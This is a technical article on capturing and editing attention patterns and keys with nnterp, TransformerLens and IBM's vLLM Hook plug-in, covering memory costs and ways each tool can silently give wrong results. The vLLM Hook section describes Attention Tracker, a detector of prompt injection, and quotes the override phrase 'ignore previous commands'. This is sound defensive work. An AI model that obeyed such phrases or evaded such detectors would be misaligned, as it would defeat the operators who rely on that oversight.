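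A hook can switch off a head without access to its attention weights by setting the head's output to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, the input to the output projection (the module `o_proj`) holds the 32 head outputs end to end, 128 numbers each. Counting from zero, head 5 occupies numbers 640 to 767. A hook that sets those numbers to zero before the projection runs has the same effect as a head mask, and it also works with fused attention.

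### Kimi-Linear's override

A model's developer can also publish code that ignores a request for eager attention. In *HF modeling code forcing FA2*, Qubitium reported this about Kimi-Linear, a Moonshot model that combines latent attention with a form of linear attention. A copy of the code posted by mark-arts confirms the report. If a user requests any attention function other than FlashAttention-2, the model's constructor logs two warnings and selects FlashAttention-2 anyway.

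The file contains an eager function, and the latent-attention layers look up the setting each time they run, so changing the setting back after loading should work. But these layers discard the attention weights that the eager function returns. To get them, a researcher has to edit the file or capture the weights inside the function. The linear-attention layers have no softmax and therefore no attention pattern of the usual kind.

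Kimi-Linear's code expands the latent vectors into separate keys and values for every head and, unlike vLLM's, caches them. This helps researchers because per-head keys exist during decode too, but it gives up the memory savings of latent attention.

Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has the same override, according to a user report on Hugging Face that lists six problems with the code. The user patched them and built a 90-million-parameter version of the model with random weights. Under greedy decoding, its output matched that of an independent engine, llama.cpp, token for token. This is good evidence that the patched code implements the right architecture, but it doesn't show how closely eager attention would reproduce the full model on a GPU.

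### nnterp: reading and editing the pattern

The `output_attentions` option returns attention patterns after the run ends, too late to change them. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a library that makes them available during the run. It builds on NNsight, a tool for reading and changing values inside PyTorch models, and uses Hugging Face's own model code. It also gives corresponding parts of different models the same name. For example, it uses `layers` for both GPT-2's `transformer.h` and Llama's `model.layers`.

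A user loads the model with `enable_attention_probs=True`, which selects eager attention, according to nnterp's *Documentation*. The attention weights for layer 5 are then in `model.attention_probabilities[5]`. An ordinary hook could not reach them, because hooks only access a module's inputs and outputs, and the weights are a variable inside the module's code. NNsight's `source` feature gives access to such variables. nnterp usually takes the weights after dropout, just before the model multiplies them by the values, so an edit affects everything downstream.

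This access depends on details of Hugging Face's code and can break if a developer renames the variable. Since version 5, Hugging Face has planned a minor release every week instead of every five weeks. To add a model, a user finds where its forward pass computes the attention weights, writes a short function that points there, and tests it on dummy input.

nnterp's *Advanced Features* gives an example of an edit in GPT-2. It sets all weights on the first token to zero and divides each row by its new sum. In exact arithmetic, this is equivalent to setting those scores to minus infinity before softmax. But the example has a flaw. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row becomes all zeros, and dividing by the sum means dividing zero by zero. The result is not a number, and later layers should spread it to every other token. Leaving the first row alone avoids the problem.

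When nnterp loads a model, it runs four kinds of check:

- Each module's output has the expected shape.
- The rows of the attention patterns sum to one.
- Interventions change the model's output.
- Skipping layers has the expected causal effect.

These checks have already caught one serious problem. In Transformers 4.54, Llama and Qwen layers began to return a plain tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple containing the tensor. Existing code that took item 0 of the output had been getting the whole tensor, but now got only the values for the first prompt in the batch. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments and that nnterp's checks caught it on the first day. He also cautions that the checks don't guarantee correctness. For instance, the missing mask of 2024 would have passed the test on row sums.

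Dumas lists 26 model classes that work with nnterp in general, but in November 2025 access to the attention pattern was unfinished for four of them (DBRX, GPT-OSS, Qwen2-MoE and StableLM). Part of the difficulty with GPT-OSS may be its attention sinks, which add a learned term to the softmax denominator, as in DeepSeek-V4. A correct pattern could therefore fail nnterp's check on row sums. Hugging Face does not support SDPA for GPT-OSS because the sinks require the full set of scores before softmax. The list includes no DeepSeek or other latent-attention models.

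nnterp's accessors for attention modules return the sum over all heads. Access to queries, keys and values was still on Dumas's list of future work. However, the modules keep their original names as well, so a user can read single head outputs at the input to `o_proj`, as described above.

### Time and memory

Eager attention needs more memory while it runs than the finished pattern takes up. The eager function in Kimi-Linear's file, which follows the usual Transformers design, computes scores in 16 bits, applies softmax in 32 bits and converts the weights back to 16 bits. At peak memory use, a layer holds at least one 16-bit table and one 32-bit table, which together take six bytes per entry.

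The function also passes over these tables several times. It writes the scores, scales them, adds the mask, applies softmax, converts the weights and reads them again to multiply them by the values. Together, these steps move at least 24 bytes per entry to and from main memory. Published timings of this code at different prompt lengths are scarce, so the table gives calculated minimums for Llama 3.1 8B on an A100 with a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second. The last column gives the time fused attention would take if the chip ran at its theoretical peak and skipped the masked half of the pattern.

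| Prompt tokens | Eager working memory, one layer | Eager attention, all layers | Fused attention, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.2 GB | 13 ms | 0.9 ms |
| 4,096 | 3.2 GB | 0.21 s | 14 ms |
| 16,384 | 52 GB | 3.3 s | 0.23 s |

Real fused kernels don't reach the peak, so the actual ratio is smaller than these figures imply. In the GPT-2 measurement by Dao and colleagues, standard attention took 5.7 times as long as FlashAttention. The rest of Llama 3.1 8B takes at least 0.8 seconds to process 16,384 tokens. By this estimate, switching to eager attention makes the whole prefill take about four times as long.

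Memory usually limits prompt length before running time does. `output_attentions=True` keeps the attention patterns of all 32 layers until the run ends. On an 80-gigabyte A100, where the weights take up 16 gigabytes, that limits the prompt to a little over 5,000 tokens. With nnterp, a researcher can save one layer's pattern and discard the others, which raises the limit to roughly 14,000 to 18,000 tokens, depending on whether PyTorch makes another 32-bit copy of the scores.

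Eager attention also slows decoding, even though each step computes only one row of attention scores per head. In grouped-query models, the eager function first copies each shared key and value for every query head that uses it. With a context of 16,384 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B moves about 19 gigabytes for attention per new token, compared with about 2 gigabytes for a fused kernel. The model also reads 16 gigabytes of weights either way, so each token takes about twice as long with eager attention.

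Running slower, unfused attention code does not always let the user see the attention pattern. Hugging Face's *Fix silent SDPA math-kernel fallback for GQA when key/value head_dim > 256* describes a case in which PyTorch's fused kernels could not share keys between heads whose vectors were longer than 256 numbers, as in some layers of Gemma 4. SDPA silently switched to unfused code, which stored the full table of scores and ran out of memory on long prompts. A user would have had no access to that table, because SDPA returns only the head outputs.

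### Rounding differences and outright bugs

In 16-bit arithmetic, eager attention is normally less precise than FlashAttention, although researchers often treat it as the reference. FlashAttention keeps its scores in 32 bits, while the usual eager function rounds them to 16 bits before softmax. This rounding can change an attention weight by several percent when the scores are large.

Such differences build up through the layers, because each layer computes its queries and keys from slightly different vectors, but they usually stay small. In a test of the protein-folding model ESMFold2 with random weights, SDPA reproduced the older code's output exactly, and eager attention differed from it by at most 0.0013. This is weak evidence about how large the differences would be in a large language model on a long prompt.

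Before version 5, Transformers loaded models in 32 bits by default. According to the *release notes*, it now loads them in the precision in which the developer saved them, often bfloat16. The same script can therefore return slightly different attention patterns after the upgrade, even if it uses eager attention in both versions.

Repeating the comparison in 32 bits is a good way to tell rounding from a bug. A 32-bit number is about 65,000 times as precise as a bfloat16 number, so differences caused by rounding should almost vanish, while those caused by a missing mask or a wrong scale will stay. FlashAttention doesn't support 32-bit numbers, but one of the kernels available through SDPA does. An even simpler test for a missing causal mask is to change the last token of a prompt, which should leave the model's outputs at all earlier tokens exactly as they were.

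Any such comparison should exclude padding tokens. Two implementations can compute quite different vectors at those positions without affecting the real tokens, which never attend to padding.

### Rerunning a saved transcript

Small differences matter more when the model generates text. If the two most likely tokens are so close at one position in a thousand that rounding changes which one is chosen, the fast and slow versions have only about a 37% chance of producing the same 1,000 tokens. To see what the heads did during a particular answer, researchers can save the token IDs of the whole transcript and run them through the eager model as a prompt, so that both runs process the same tokens. Generating the answer again in eager mode may produce different tokens, and so may converting saved text back into tokens.

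Switching to eager attention works well when the answer doesn't depend on small rounding differences. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on one earlier name, rounding will not move that weight to another word. The method also works well for testing whether a head behaves like an induction head, or whether switching it off greatly reduces the probability of the answer. As a further check, each token's probability can be logged during the fast run and compared with the eager model's. If the probabilities are nearly the same, the two runs probably agree on most of what matters, although matching outputs can't prove that every head had the same attention pattern.

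A rerun with eager attention is much weaker evidence about why the model chose one of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, because eager attention does not reproduce the rounding that settled the choice. The rerun can also show attention weights that had no effect in the original run, if the fast kernel skipped those blocks or rounded small weights to zero. If the serving software had a bug, such as a wrong mask or a damaged cache entry, the eager model may process the transcript correctly and show sensible attention patterns, even though faulty ones produced the original answer.

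## TransformerLens: one set of names for three kinds of attention

nnterp gives the layers of different models a common name but leaves queries, keys and values wherever each model's developer put them. TransformerLens, an open-source library for the same kind of research, names nearly every intermediate value inside attention. A researcher who wants the keys in layer 5 asks for `blocks.5.attn.hook_k`, whether the model is GPT-2 or Llama. What comes back depends on the architecture, and on which of the library's two designs the researcher is using.

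### Two designs

The older design, HookedTransformer, is a complete transformer written in the library's own code. It copies each model's weights into that code, so every model has the same hooks in the same places. But someone has to fit each new architecture into the code, and any departure from the original model is a possible bug. HookedTransformer covered roughly two dozen model families when version 2 was released, according to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), the maintainer's announcement of the next version.

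Version 3, released in April 2026, introduced TransformerBridge, which loads the original Hugging Face model and wraps it. A short adapter for each architecture maps Hugging Face's names to the library's, so Llama's `k_proj` in layer 5 becomes `blocks.5.attn.k`. The bridge supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models at launch. HookedTransformer still works in version 3, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version. Developers have also suspended its end-to-end tests, according to *AGENTS.md*, the TransformerLens guide for contributors, so changes to it are now tested less thoroughly.

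The bridge uses as much memory as eager attention, because TransformerLens forces Hugging Face's eager code to capture scores and patterns. It also loads models in 32 bits by default, which doubles the size of everything compared with 16 bits, so Llama 3.1 8B takes 32 gigabytes. A run that caches every hook stores both the scores and the pattern for each head, and on an 80-gigabyte A100 these two tables alone would fill the remaining memory at about 2,400 tokens. Caching only a few hooks raises the limit considerably.

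### Weight processing

HookedTransformer normally rewrites a model's weights when it loads them, which makes some analyses easier. The bridge leaves the weights alone unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists four steps that this call performs by default. In exact arithmetic, none of them changes the model's predictions, but each changes some internal values:

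| Step | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fold normalization scales into the next weights | the vector after normalization | queries, keys, values, patterns |
| Center the weights that write to the residual stream | residual-stream vectors | everything after the next normalization |
| Center the output vocabulary weights | all logits at a token, by the same amount | probabilities |
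| Fold value biases into the output bias | values, head outputs | the attention layer's output |

The first step works because a model multiplies each normalized vector $\hat{x}$ by learned scales γ before computing keys, and the key matrix can absorb those scales:

$$W_K(\gamma\odot\hat{x})=\left(W_K\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\right)\hat{x}$$

The key is the same either way, but a hook placed right after normalization reads $\hat{x}$ in one case and $\gamma\odot\hat{x}$ in the other.

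The last step matters most for work on single heads. Some models, including GPT-2, add a fixed bias *b* to every value. The weights in a row sum to one, so the bias passes straight through to the head output:

$$\sum_j w_j(v_j+b)=\sum_j w_j v_j+b$$

The library can therefore remove *b* from the head and add its effect to the layer's output bias. Suppose the values in the "Aunt Sally Aunt" example, (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), already include a bias of (0, 1). After folding, the head output for the last token is (0.335, 0.420) instead of (0.335, 1.420). Zeroing the head now removes less, because the bias's contribution stays in the layer's output. So two researchers who zero the same GPT-2 head, one with processed weights and one without, can get different results even though their models made identical predictions beforehand.

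Head outputs in Llama 3.1 do not change, because the model has no value biases. Its normalization does not subtract the mean, so centering the weights that write to the residual stream would alter its predictions and must be left out. A fifth step, off by default, refactors the query-key and value-output products, which can change the keys while preserving the attention scores.

The processing overwrites the weights, and the only way to undo it is to reload the model. Anyone who just wants the old hook names can pass `no_processing=True`, which keeps the original weights.

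### A key in ordinary attention

For GPT-2, TransformerLens caches each layer's keys in an array with dimensions for the prompt, the token, the head and the numbers in the key. `cache["blocks.3.attn.hook_k"][0, 10, 5]` therefore returns the 64 numbers in head 5's key at token 10 in layer 3.

The bridge changes the computation even for GPT-2, which computes queries, keys and values with one large matrix. The bridge splits this matrix into three and runs the parts separately, so that each has its own hook. The results match the original apart from rounding.

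In models that rotate their keys by position, such as Llama, `hook_k` captures the key before the rotation and `hook_rot_k` captures it afterwards, according to TransformerLens' *position_embeddings_attention module*. Qwen3 and some other models also normalize their keys, and HookedTransformer does this after `hook_k` too.

### The same key when heads share it

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads and eight KV heads. HookedTransformer stores the eight sets of key and value weights and, by default, computes eight keys per token. `hook_k` captures these keys before the code repeats each one four times to match the query heads. The correct index for a query head's key is therefore the head number divided by four, rounded down. Query head 5 uses KV head 1, while index 5 returns the key that query heads 20 to 23 use. Using the query head number as the index raises no error for heads 0 to 7, but is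 out of range from head 8 onwards.

A setting called `ungroup_grouped_query_attention` changes this. With it on, TransformerLens' *grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) repeats the weights before computing the keys, so the hook sees 32 keys per token. These are the results for one prompt of *N* tokens:

| | Setting off | Setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Shape at `hook_k` and `hook_v` | 1 × *N* × 8 × 128 | 1 × *N* × 32 × 128 |
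| Query heads that an edit to one key affects | 4 | 1 |
| Shape of the `W_K` property in one layer | 32 × 4,096 × 128 | 32 × 4,096 × 128 |
| Cached keys and values, all layers, 16,384 tokens, 16-bit | 2.1 GB | 8.6 GB |

The extra 6.4 gigabytes matter only if the researcher caches the keys and values of every layer. The code makes the repeated copies either way, because it uses them to compute the scores.

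With the setting on, a researcher can edit head 5's key without changing the keys of heads 4, 6 and 7, even though all four heads have the same key on every prompt in the unedited model.

Whatever the setting, reading the `W_K` property creates a new array of 32 matrices by repeating the eight stored ones. Setting `W_K[5]` to zero therefore changes only that temporary array, and the model runs exactly as before. The same line works in ordinary attention, where `W_K` is the stored weight itself. Assigning a whole new array to the property replaces the eight stored matrices, so a researcher who assigns 32 matrices would get 128 the next time they read `W_K`.

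### What the bridge returns for shared keys

The bridge's documentation is inconsistent about shared keys. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives the shape at the key hook as prompt, token, `n_heads` and `d_head`, which would mean 32 keys for Llama 3.1 8B, and never mentions KV heads. The *Architecture Adapter Specification* splits the key weights by KV head, and the *attention module* states that the `W_K` property does the same, which gives eight. Yet the migration guide lists `W_K` among the features that work identically in both designs. A loop over 32 query heads that worked in HookedTransformer would take the wrong key matrix for heads 1 to 7 and then fail at head 8.

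For models that compute queries, keys and values with one matrix, TransformerLens' *joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026) by default splits each of the three into as many pieces as there are query heads. With Llama's head counts, a token's eight keys contain 1,024 numbers in total, which the default would split into 32 pieces of 32 numbers. The result would have the expected number of heads, but each "key" would be only a quarter of a real one. An adapter can prevent this by supplying its own rule.

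The function that prepares processed weights also uses the number of query heads for the key matrix. Depending on how Llama's 4,096-by-1,024 matrix is oriented, reshaping it either fails or returns 32 meaningless slices. The code ignores the error if the reshaping fails, so a key's shape is worth printing before use. For Llama 3.1 8B, the last two dimensions should be 8 and 128, or 32 and 128 if the library has repeated the keys.

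A subtler problem affects `hook_attn_in`, an optional hook that gives each head its own copy of the layer's input. In ordinary attention, changing copy 5 changes the query, key and value of head 5. In a grouped-query model with one combined matrix and eight KV heads, the code passes the first eight copies to the KV heads, so changing copy 5 changes the query of head 5 and the keys and values used by heads 20 to 23. In the May 2026 version, the library's tests never ran the line of code that does this.

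The bridge's code for these models also has no equivalent of the ungrouping setting and always repeats the keys after the hook. A researcher can get the effect of changing a key for one head by editing that head's scores at `hook_attn_scores`, which has a separate table for each query head.

### Latent attention: new names and missing ones

In DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models, each head's key comes from a latent vector that all the heads share. The bridge follows Hugging Face's code for these models, which expands the latent vectors, and reruns it one step at a time. TransformerLens' *mla_attention module* lists the hooks along the way:

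- `hook_q_latent` and `hook_kv_latent` capture the compressed vectors.
- `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k` capture the parts that carry position, after rotation.
- `hook_q`, `hook_k` and `hook_v` capture the finished queries, keys and values.
- `hook_attn_scores` and `hook_pattern` capture the scores and the weights.
- `hook_z` captures the head outputs.

TransformerLens exposes each head's key at each token, although a serving engine such as vLLM never computes that key during decode. In DeepSeek-V3, the key consists of 128 content numbers specific to the head and 64 position numbers shared by all heads.

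`hook_k` captures the key before rotation in Llama, but after the position part has been rotated in DeepSeek's models. A researcher who compares keys across positions in both would be comparing unrotated vectors with partly rotated ones. Using only the 128 content numbers in DeepSeek's keys avoids this.

The name `hook_result` is also reused. In HookedTransformer it holds each head's separate contribution to the residual stream, after the output projection. In the latent-attention bridge it is an alias for the layer's output, the sum over all heads. Anyone who needs separate contributions from the bridge has to multiply each head's part of `hook_z` by its slice of the output projection.

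The documentation does not specify whether `hook_kv_latent` captures the latent vector before or after the model normalizes it. A researcher can find out by multiplying the captured vector by one head's key matrix. If the result matches the 128 content numbers at `hook_k`, `hook_kv_latent` captures the vector after normalization.

The bridge provides no `W_Q`, `W_K` or `W_V` for latent attention and directs users to the model's own compression and expansion matrices. Multiplying a head's two key matrices together would not give a valid `W_K`, because DeepSeek-V3 normalizes the vector between the two multiplications, so no fixed matrix turns the layer's input into the key. The product would also leave out the position key. An analysis written for ordinary attention would still run on this product and return plausible numbers, but for a calculation the model does not perform.

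The bridge also drops `hook_q_input`, `hook_k_input` and `hook_v_input`, which in other models let a researcher separately change the input to a head's query, key or value. In latent attention, keys and values start from a joint compression, so there is no separate input to change. TransformerLens' *block module* gives these models their own class, `MLABlockBridge`, so that people reading the adapter can see that the hooks are absent. It does something similar for Pythia and GPT-J, whose attention and feed-forward parts both read the same vector, so there is no residual stream between the two parts and the bridge has no hook for one.

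Constructing missing values can be worthwhile. Repeating Llama's keys lets a researcher run the same head-by-head experiment on GPT-2 and Llama, and the repeated keys equal the ones each head uses. A constructed `W_K` for DeepSeek-V3 would not correspond exactly to the model in this way. Leaving the name out stops the researcher's code with an error, which is annoying but easy to notice. Keeping a name but changing its meaning, as with `hook_k` and `hook_result`, is riskier than constructing a value or leaving the name out, because old code keeps running.

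### Where `hook_pattern` gets its values

Larson's description of the bridge as keeping Hugging Face's implementation is only partly true of attention. The simplest version of the bridge calls Hugging Face's attention module and passes any attention weights the module returns to `hook_pattern`. The module has already used the weights by then, so a researcher can read the pattern but cannot change the head's output by editing it. The scores before softmax are not available.

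For Llama, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and similar models, the bridge therefore recomputes attention in its own code. It gets the queries, keys and values from the model's projections, applies the rotation, repeats any shared keys, computes the scores and adds the mask. It passes the scores through `hook_attn_scores`, applies softmax and passes the resulting weights through `hook_pattern`. It then multiplies that hook's output by the values, so an edit to the scores or the weights affects everything downstream. The code for GPT-2 and latent attention works the same way.

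HookedTransformer's attention patterns have four dimensions, starting with the prompt. *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists only three for the bridge, starting with the head. Index 0 could therefore mean either the first prompt or the first head, so the pattern's shape is also worth checking.

Recomputing attention brings back the risk that the bridge was meant to remove, because the library's code can again differ from the model's. This happened several times during TransformerLens' development. Llama's rotation pairs each number in the first half of a vector with the number half a vector later, while some other models pair neighboring numbers. When developers added one of these, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the bridge's attention used Llama's pairing, and its logits differed from Hugging Face's by up to 13.6. Similarly, the latent-attention code read the setting that selects the pairing but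 never applied it, which caused differences of about 0.005 in one test. The developers fixed both faults. DeepSeek-V3 uses the affected setting, but its existing tests apparently passed both before and after the fix, so they did not detect the mistake.

Another bug kept the bridge's wrappers in training mode. In models configured with dropout, the recomputed attention then discarded weights at random, so the same prompt could give a different pattern each time.

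When the code is right, the differences are small. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives these typical upper limits for the largest difference between the bridge and Hugging Face:

| Comparison | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, both eager | 0.00005 |
| 32-bit, Hugging Face using SDPA | 0.0005 |
| bfloat16, both eager | 0.01 |

A comment in the bridge's source gives the SDPA figure as about 0.001 instead. If it's unclear whether a difference in a 32-bit comparison comes from rounding or a bug, the guide recommends repeating the comparison in 64 bits, which should shrink rounding differences by about eight orders of magnitude.

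The guide's sample comparison uses a single-token prompt, which is a poor test of attention. In ordinary softmax attention, a lone token's weight on itself is 1 whatever its score, so wrong keys, a wrong rotation or a wrong scale cannot affect the output. The guide does recommend moving on to longer prompts, which are needed to test attention properly.

Small differences can also have large effects in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. If rounding changes the router's choice, later heads receive noticeably different vectors. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the absolute error in Mixtral's logits had a standard deviation of around 0.002 in half precision. It recommends skipping weight processing. The same advice makes sense for DeepSeek-V3, which is also a mixture-of-experts model.

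### Models that keep their own attention code

When an attention layer is too unusual for the bridge's standard code, an adapter can set `maintain_native_attention`, which leaves Hugging Face's implementation in place. The documentation suggests this for attention sinks (the extra softmax term in GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4) and for specialized rotations.

Llama 4 uses the setting because recomputing its attention correctly would mean copying most of the original code. Some of its layers rotate queries and keys in an unusual format and then normalize them. Others have no rotation and rescale the queries instead, and some layers restrict attention to chunks of the text. The bridge therefore omits the hooks inside the calculation, including those for the rotated keys and the scores. If the module returns its attention weights, users can still read the pattern but not edit it.

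Hooks on the surrounding modules can still work. A separate key projection gives the key before rotation, and the input to the output projection gives every head's output, which a researcher can read or overwrite. Apple's OpenELM offers less access, because it computes queries, keys and values with one matrix and varies the number of heads from layer to layer. Its adapter also relies on the original attention code, and according to TransformerLens' *supported_architectures package*, individual query, key and value hooks are not available. The library therefore has no name for the key of one head at one token in OpenELM. To get it, a researcher has to hook the combined projection in the underlying Hugging Face model and use that layer's head counts to work out which numbers belong to the key.

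## vLLM Hook: saving queries and keys and recomputing chosen heads

nnterp and TransformerLens run a model in research code. Companies that offer a model to users run it in a serving engine such as vLLM, which uses fused kernels and never stores an attention pattern. vLLM Hook, an open-source plug-in from IBM Research, copies queries and keys while the engine runs and recomputes the attention weights of chosen heads afterwards. The queries and keys come from the fast run itself, so rounding differences do not build up through the layers, as they can when a researcher reruns a transcript with eager attention. The main risk is that the recomputation treats the saved vectors differently from the kernel.

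### What a serving engine adds

At each step, vLLM joins tokens from many requests into one array. One user's prompt might fill the first 500 rows, and the next 30 rows might hold one new token each for 30 other users. A hook receives the whole array and has to use the engine's records to match each row to its request. vLLM can also split a long prompt into chunks and process them in separate steps, so a tool may have to join one prompt's keys from several captures.

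vLLM divides the KV cache into pages, by default of 16 tokens each, and assigns pages to a request as its text grows, so the keys of one request are scattered across memory. A block table records which page holds which tokens. *RoCoKV* (2026), a method for compressing this cache, has to load the table before it can find any keys, and vLLM's own attention kernel goes through the cache page by page. A prompt of 16,384 tokens occupies 1,024 pages at the default size, and a tool that reads them in the wrong order assigns keys to the wrong token positions.

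Large models also need several GPUs, and engines often divide each layer's heads among them (tensor parallelism). With Llama 3.1 8B on four GPUs, each GPU computes eight query heads and two KV heads. Head 20, counting from zero, is the fifth head on the third GPU, so code that looks for index 20 on any one GPU will not find it.

CUDA graphs cause the most trouble for hooks. Producing a token takes hundreds of short kernels, and launching them one by one from the CPU can take longer than running them. The engine therefore records the sequence once as a graph and replays it with a single launch. According to *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), the operations, array shapes and memory addresses must stay the same between replays, and only the numbers stored at those addresses may change. Batch sizes vary, so engines record graphs for a range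 of sizes and pad smaller batches. In an example from *CoRun* (2026), a step with 31 tokens uses a graph for 32, with one dummy token.

According to *DeltaServe* (2026), vLLM can often record the whole decode step in a graph. In prefill, it records only the parts with stable shapes and runs attention outside the graph, because prompts differ in length. An ordinary Python hook inside a recorded section runs only during the recording, on dummy data, because the replay contains only GPU operations.

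### A configuration file, a worker and an analyzer

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into three parts. A configuration file lists the heads, a "worker" inside the engine captures the data, and an "analyzer" does the calculation after the run.

The example configuration is for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B. It lists 41 of the model's 1,280 heads, spread over 13 of its 40 layers. Each head is written as a pair, so `[6, 9]` means head 9 in layer 6. A setting called `last_token` makes the worker keep only the last token's query. The plug-in does not help developers choose the heads. Ko and colleagues expect them to do that beforehand, outside vLLM, for instance with eager attention in Hugging Face's library.

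The worker checks which requests in a batch are marked for capture, extracts their queries and keys from the shared array and stores them. The analyzer pairs each query head with its keys, recomputes the attention weights and reduces them to the number the application needs. According to IBM's *vLLM.hook* project page, the saved arrays can be passed from the worker to the analyzer through a remote call, shared memory or files on disk.

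The plug-in comes with workers for queries and keys, for hidden states (residual-stream vectors) and for steering. The steering worker changes hidden states at whole layers, so none of the three edits a single head or saves its output. Developers can add their own workers.

### Attention Tracker

The first use Ko and colleagues list is Attention Tracker, a prompt injection detector that Hung, Ko and colleagues published in 2025. In a prompt injection, text that the model should treat as data contains instructions, such as "ignore previous commands". The detector relies on certain heads that normally attend from the last prompt token to the original instruction. When an injection succeeds, these heads attend more to the injected text.

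For head *h*, let $a_h(I)$ be the last token's total weight on the instruction and $a_h(U)$ its total weight on the user's text. The focus score is the average share that goes to the instruction:

$$\text{focus}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\frac{a_h(I)}{a_h(I)+a_h(U)}$$

where *H* is the set of chosen heads. Suppose two heads put weights of 0.30 and 0.12 on the instruction and 0.10 and 0.08 on a harmless query. Their shares are 0.75 and 0.60, for a focus score of 0.675. If an injected command changes the weights to 0.08 and 0.05 on the instruction and 0.32 and 0.15 on the query, the score drops to 0.225. The operator flags prompts that score below some threshold.

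The detector suits the plug-in well because it needs only one row from each of 41 heads, once per prompt, before the model generates any output. Unlike many guardrails, it also doesn't make a second call to a language model. Other applications in Ko and colleagues' list need even less. For example, a method for choosing database columns reads only the last prompt token's row from a single head.

### From Python hooks to recorded copies

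Version 0 of vLLM Hook used ordinary PyTorch hooks, which required running the engine without CUDA graphs. vLLM calls this "eager mode". The engine then launches every kernel separately, but it still uses a fused attention kernel, so eager mode is unrelated to eager attention.

In version 1, released in November 2026, the worker reserves a fixed buffer for each layer before the engine records its graphs. The recorded graphs include an operation that copies queries and keys into the buffer. They can replay this copy like any other kernel because both of its GPU addresses are fixed. Before each step, the plug-in works out which rows belong to requests marked for capture, and afterwards it empties the buffers. The plug-in can move data to the CPU only after the graph has finished, because operations inside a graph may not synchronize the GPU and CPU. Ordinary hooks are still available, but only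 in eager mode.

Attention Tracker's detector uses only the prompt, but running without CUDA graphs also makes the engine generate every token of the answer more slowly, so most of the effect comes after detection is over.

### How much there is to save

In Llama 3.1 8B, one token's queries take up 32 × 128 × 2 = 8,192 bytes per layer and its keys 8 × 128 × 2 = 2,048 bytes. These are the totals for a prompt of 16,384 tokens:

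| What to save | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns of all heads | 17 GB | 550 GB |
| Queries and keys of all tokens | 168 MB | 5.4 GB |
| Last token's queries and all keys | 34 MB | 1.1 GB |
| Last token's finished weights, all heads | 1.0 MB | 34 MB |

An A100's connection to the CPU carries at most about 32 gigabytes per second. Sending all the patterns across it would take 17 seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds for all the queries and keys. This advantage disappears for prompts shorter than 160 tokens, because their patterns are smaller than their queries and keys.

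In `last_token` mode nearly all the data is keys, because one row of weights still depends on the key of every earlier token. Computing the row on the GPU and sending only the weights would cut the transfer by a factor of 32, but the engine would have to do extra work. Saving only the keys that the chosen heads use also reduces the data. Granite's 41 heads use 31 KV heads, whose keys take up 130 megabytes at 16,384 tokens, compared with 436 megabytes for all the keys in those 13 layers. Ko and colleagues describe the worker as saving the configured heads, but their simplified code selects by layer.

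Some analyses need more than the last row of the attention pattern. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attention web search agents pay to old search results over many turns. Models gave retrieved text significantly less attention than their own earlier reasoning, and attention to it fell sharply once it was more than a few turns old. Measuring this over a whole transcript requires queries from many points in the text, and these transcripts often run to tens of thousands of tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B's dimensions, the queries and keys for 32,768 tokens would take up 10.7 gigabytes, compared with 2.2 terabytes for the full attention patterns.

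The same study shows why low attention weights alone don't establish that text is useless. Replacing old search results with placeholders raised accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points for one mid-sized model with a good search tool, but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 4.8 points on another benchmark.

### What the recomputation has to copy

A recomputation starts with dot products, and the kernel may do several other things to them. Suppose the analyzer recovers scores of 1, 2 and 0 for the last token of "Aunt Sally Aunt". It applies softmax and returns 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. If the model does something else that the analyzer leaves out, the weights that the model used are different:

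| Step that the analyzer leaves out | Weights that the model used | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 1 |
| A scale half as large | 0.307, 0.506, 0.186 | 1 |
| A window of two tokens | 0, 0.881, 0.119 | 1 |
| Capping scores at 2 | 0.311, 0.566, 0.123 | 1 |
| A learned sink with *z* = 1 | 0.197, 0.534, 0.072 | 0.803 |

Llama scales attention scores by dividing them by the square root of the key length, $\sqrt{128}$ or about 11.3, but Granite 3.1 8B divides them by 128. Using Llama's rule on Granite would make every score about 11.3 times too large. If the true scores for two tokens differ by 1, the higher-scoring token should get 2.7 times the weight of the other, but the faulty recomputation would give it about 82,000 times the weight.

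Every other layer in GPT-OSS uses a sliding window of the 128 most recent tokens, and every other layer in Gemma 2 uses one of 4,096. If the recomputation omits the window, a test on a prompt that fits inside the window will not reveal the error.

**Score capping.** Gemma 2 replaces each score *s* with $50\tanh(s/50)$. This barely changes a score of 10, which becomes 9.87, but reduces a score of 50 to 38.1. The model applies the cap after scaling the scores and before masking them.

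**Learned sinks.** Leaving out GPT-OSS's extra softmax term, $e^z$, makes all the weights in a row too large by the same factor.

Whether the analyzer has to repeat rotation and normalization depends on where the worker copies the queries and keys. Ko and colleagues' sample worker copies the inputs to vLLM's attention module. In vLLM's code for Llama and Qwen3, both steps happen before that module, so repeating them would be a mistake. A hook on the key projection would capture the keys before either step.

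**Causal mask.** `last_token` mode needs no mask, but recomputing any earlier row does.

Checking that rows sum to one would catch none of these errors. vLLM Hook doesn't save the log-sum-exp, so the analyzer has to apply softmax again, which makes every row sum to one whether or not the scores are correct. Even with the log-sum-exp, the check would miss pages read in the wrong order, because order doesn't affect a sum.

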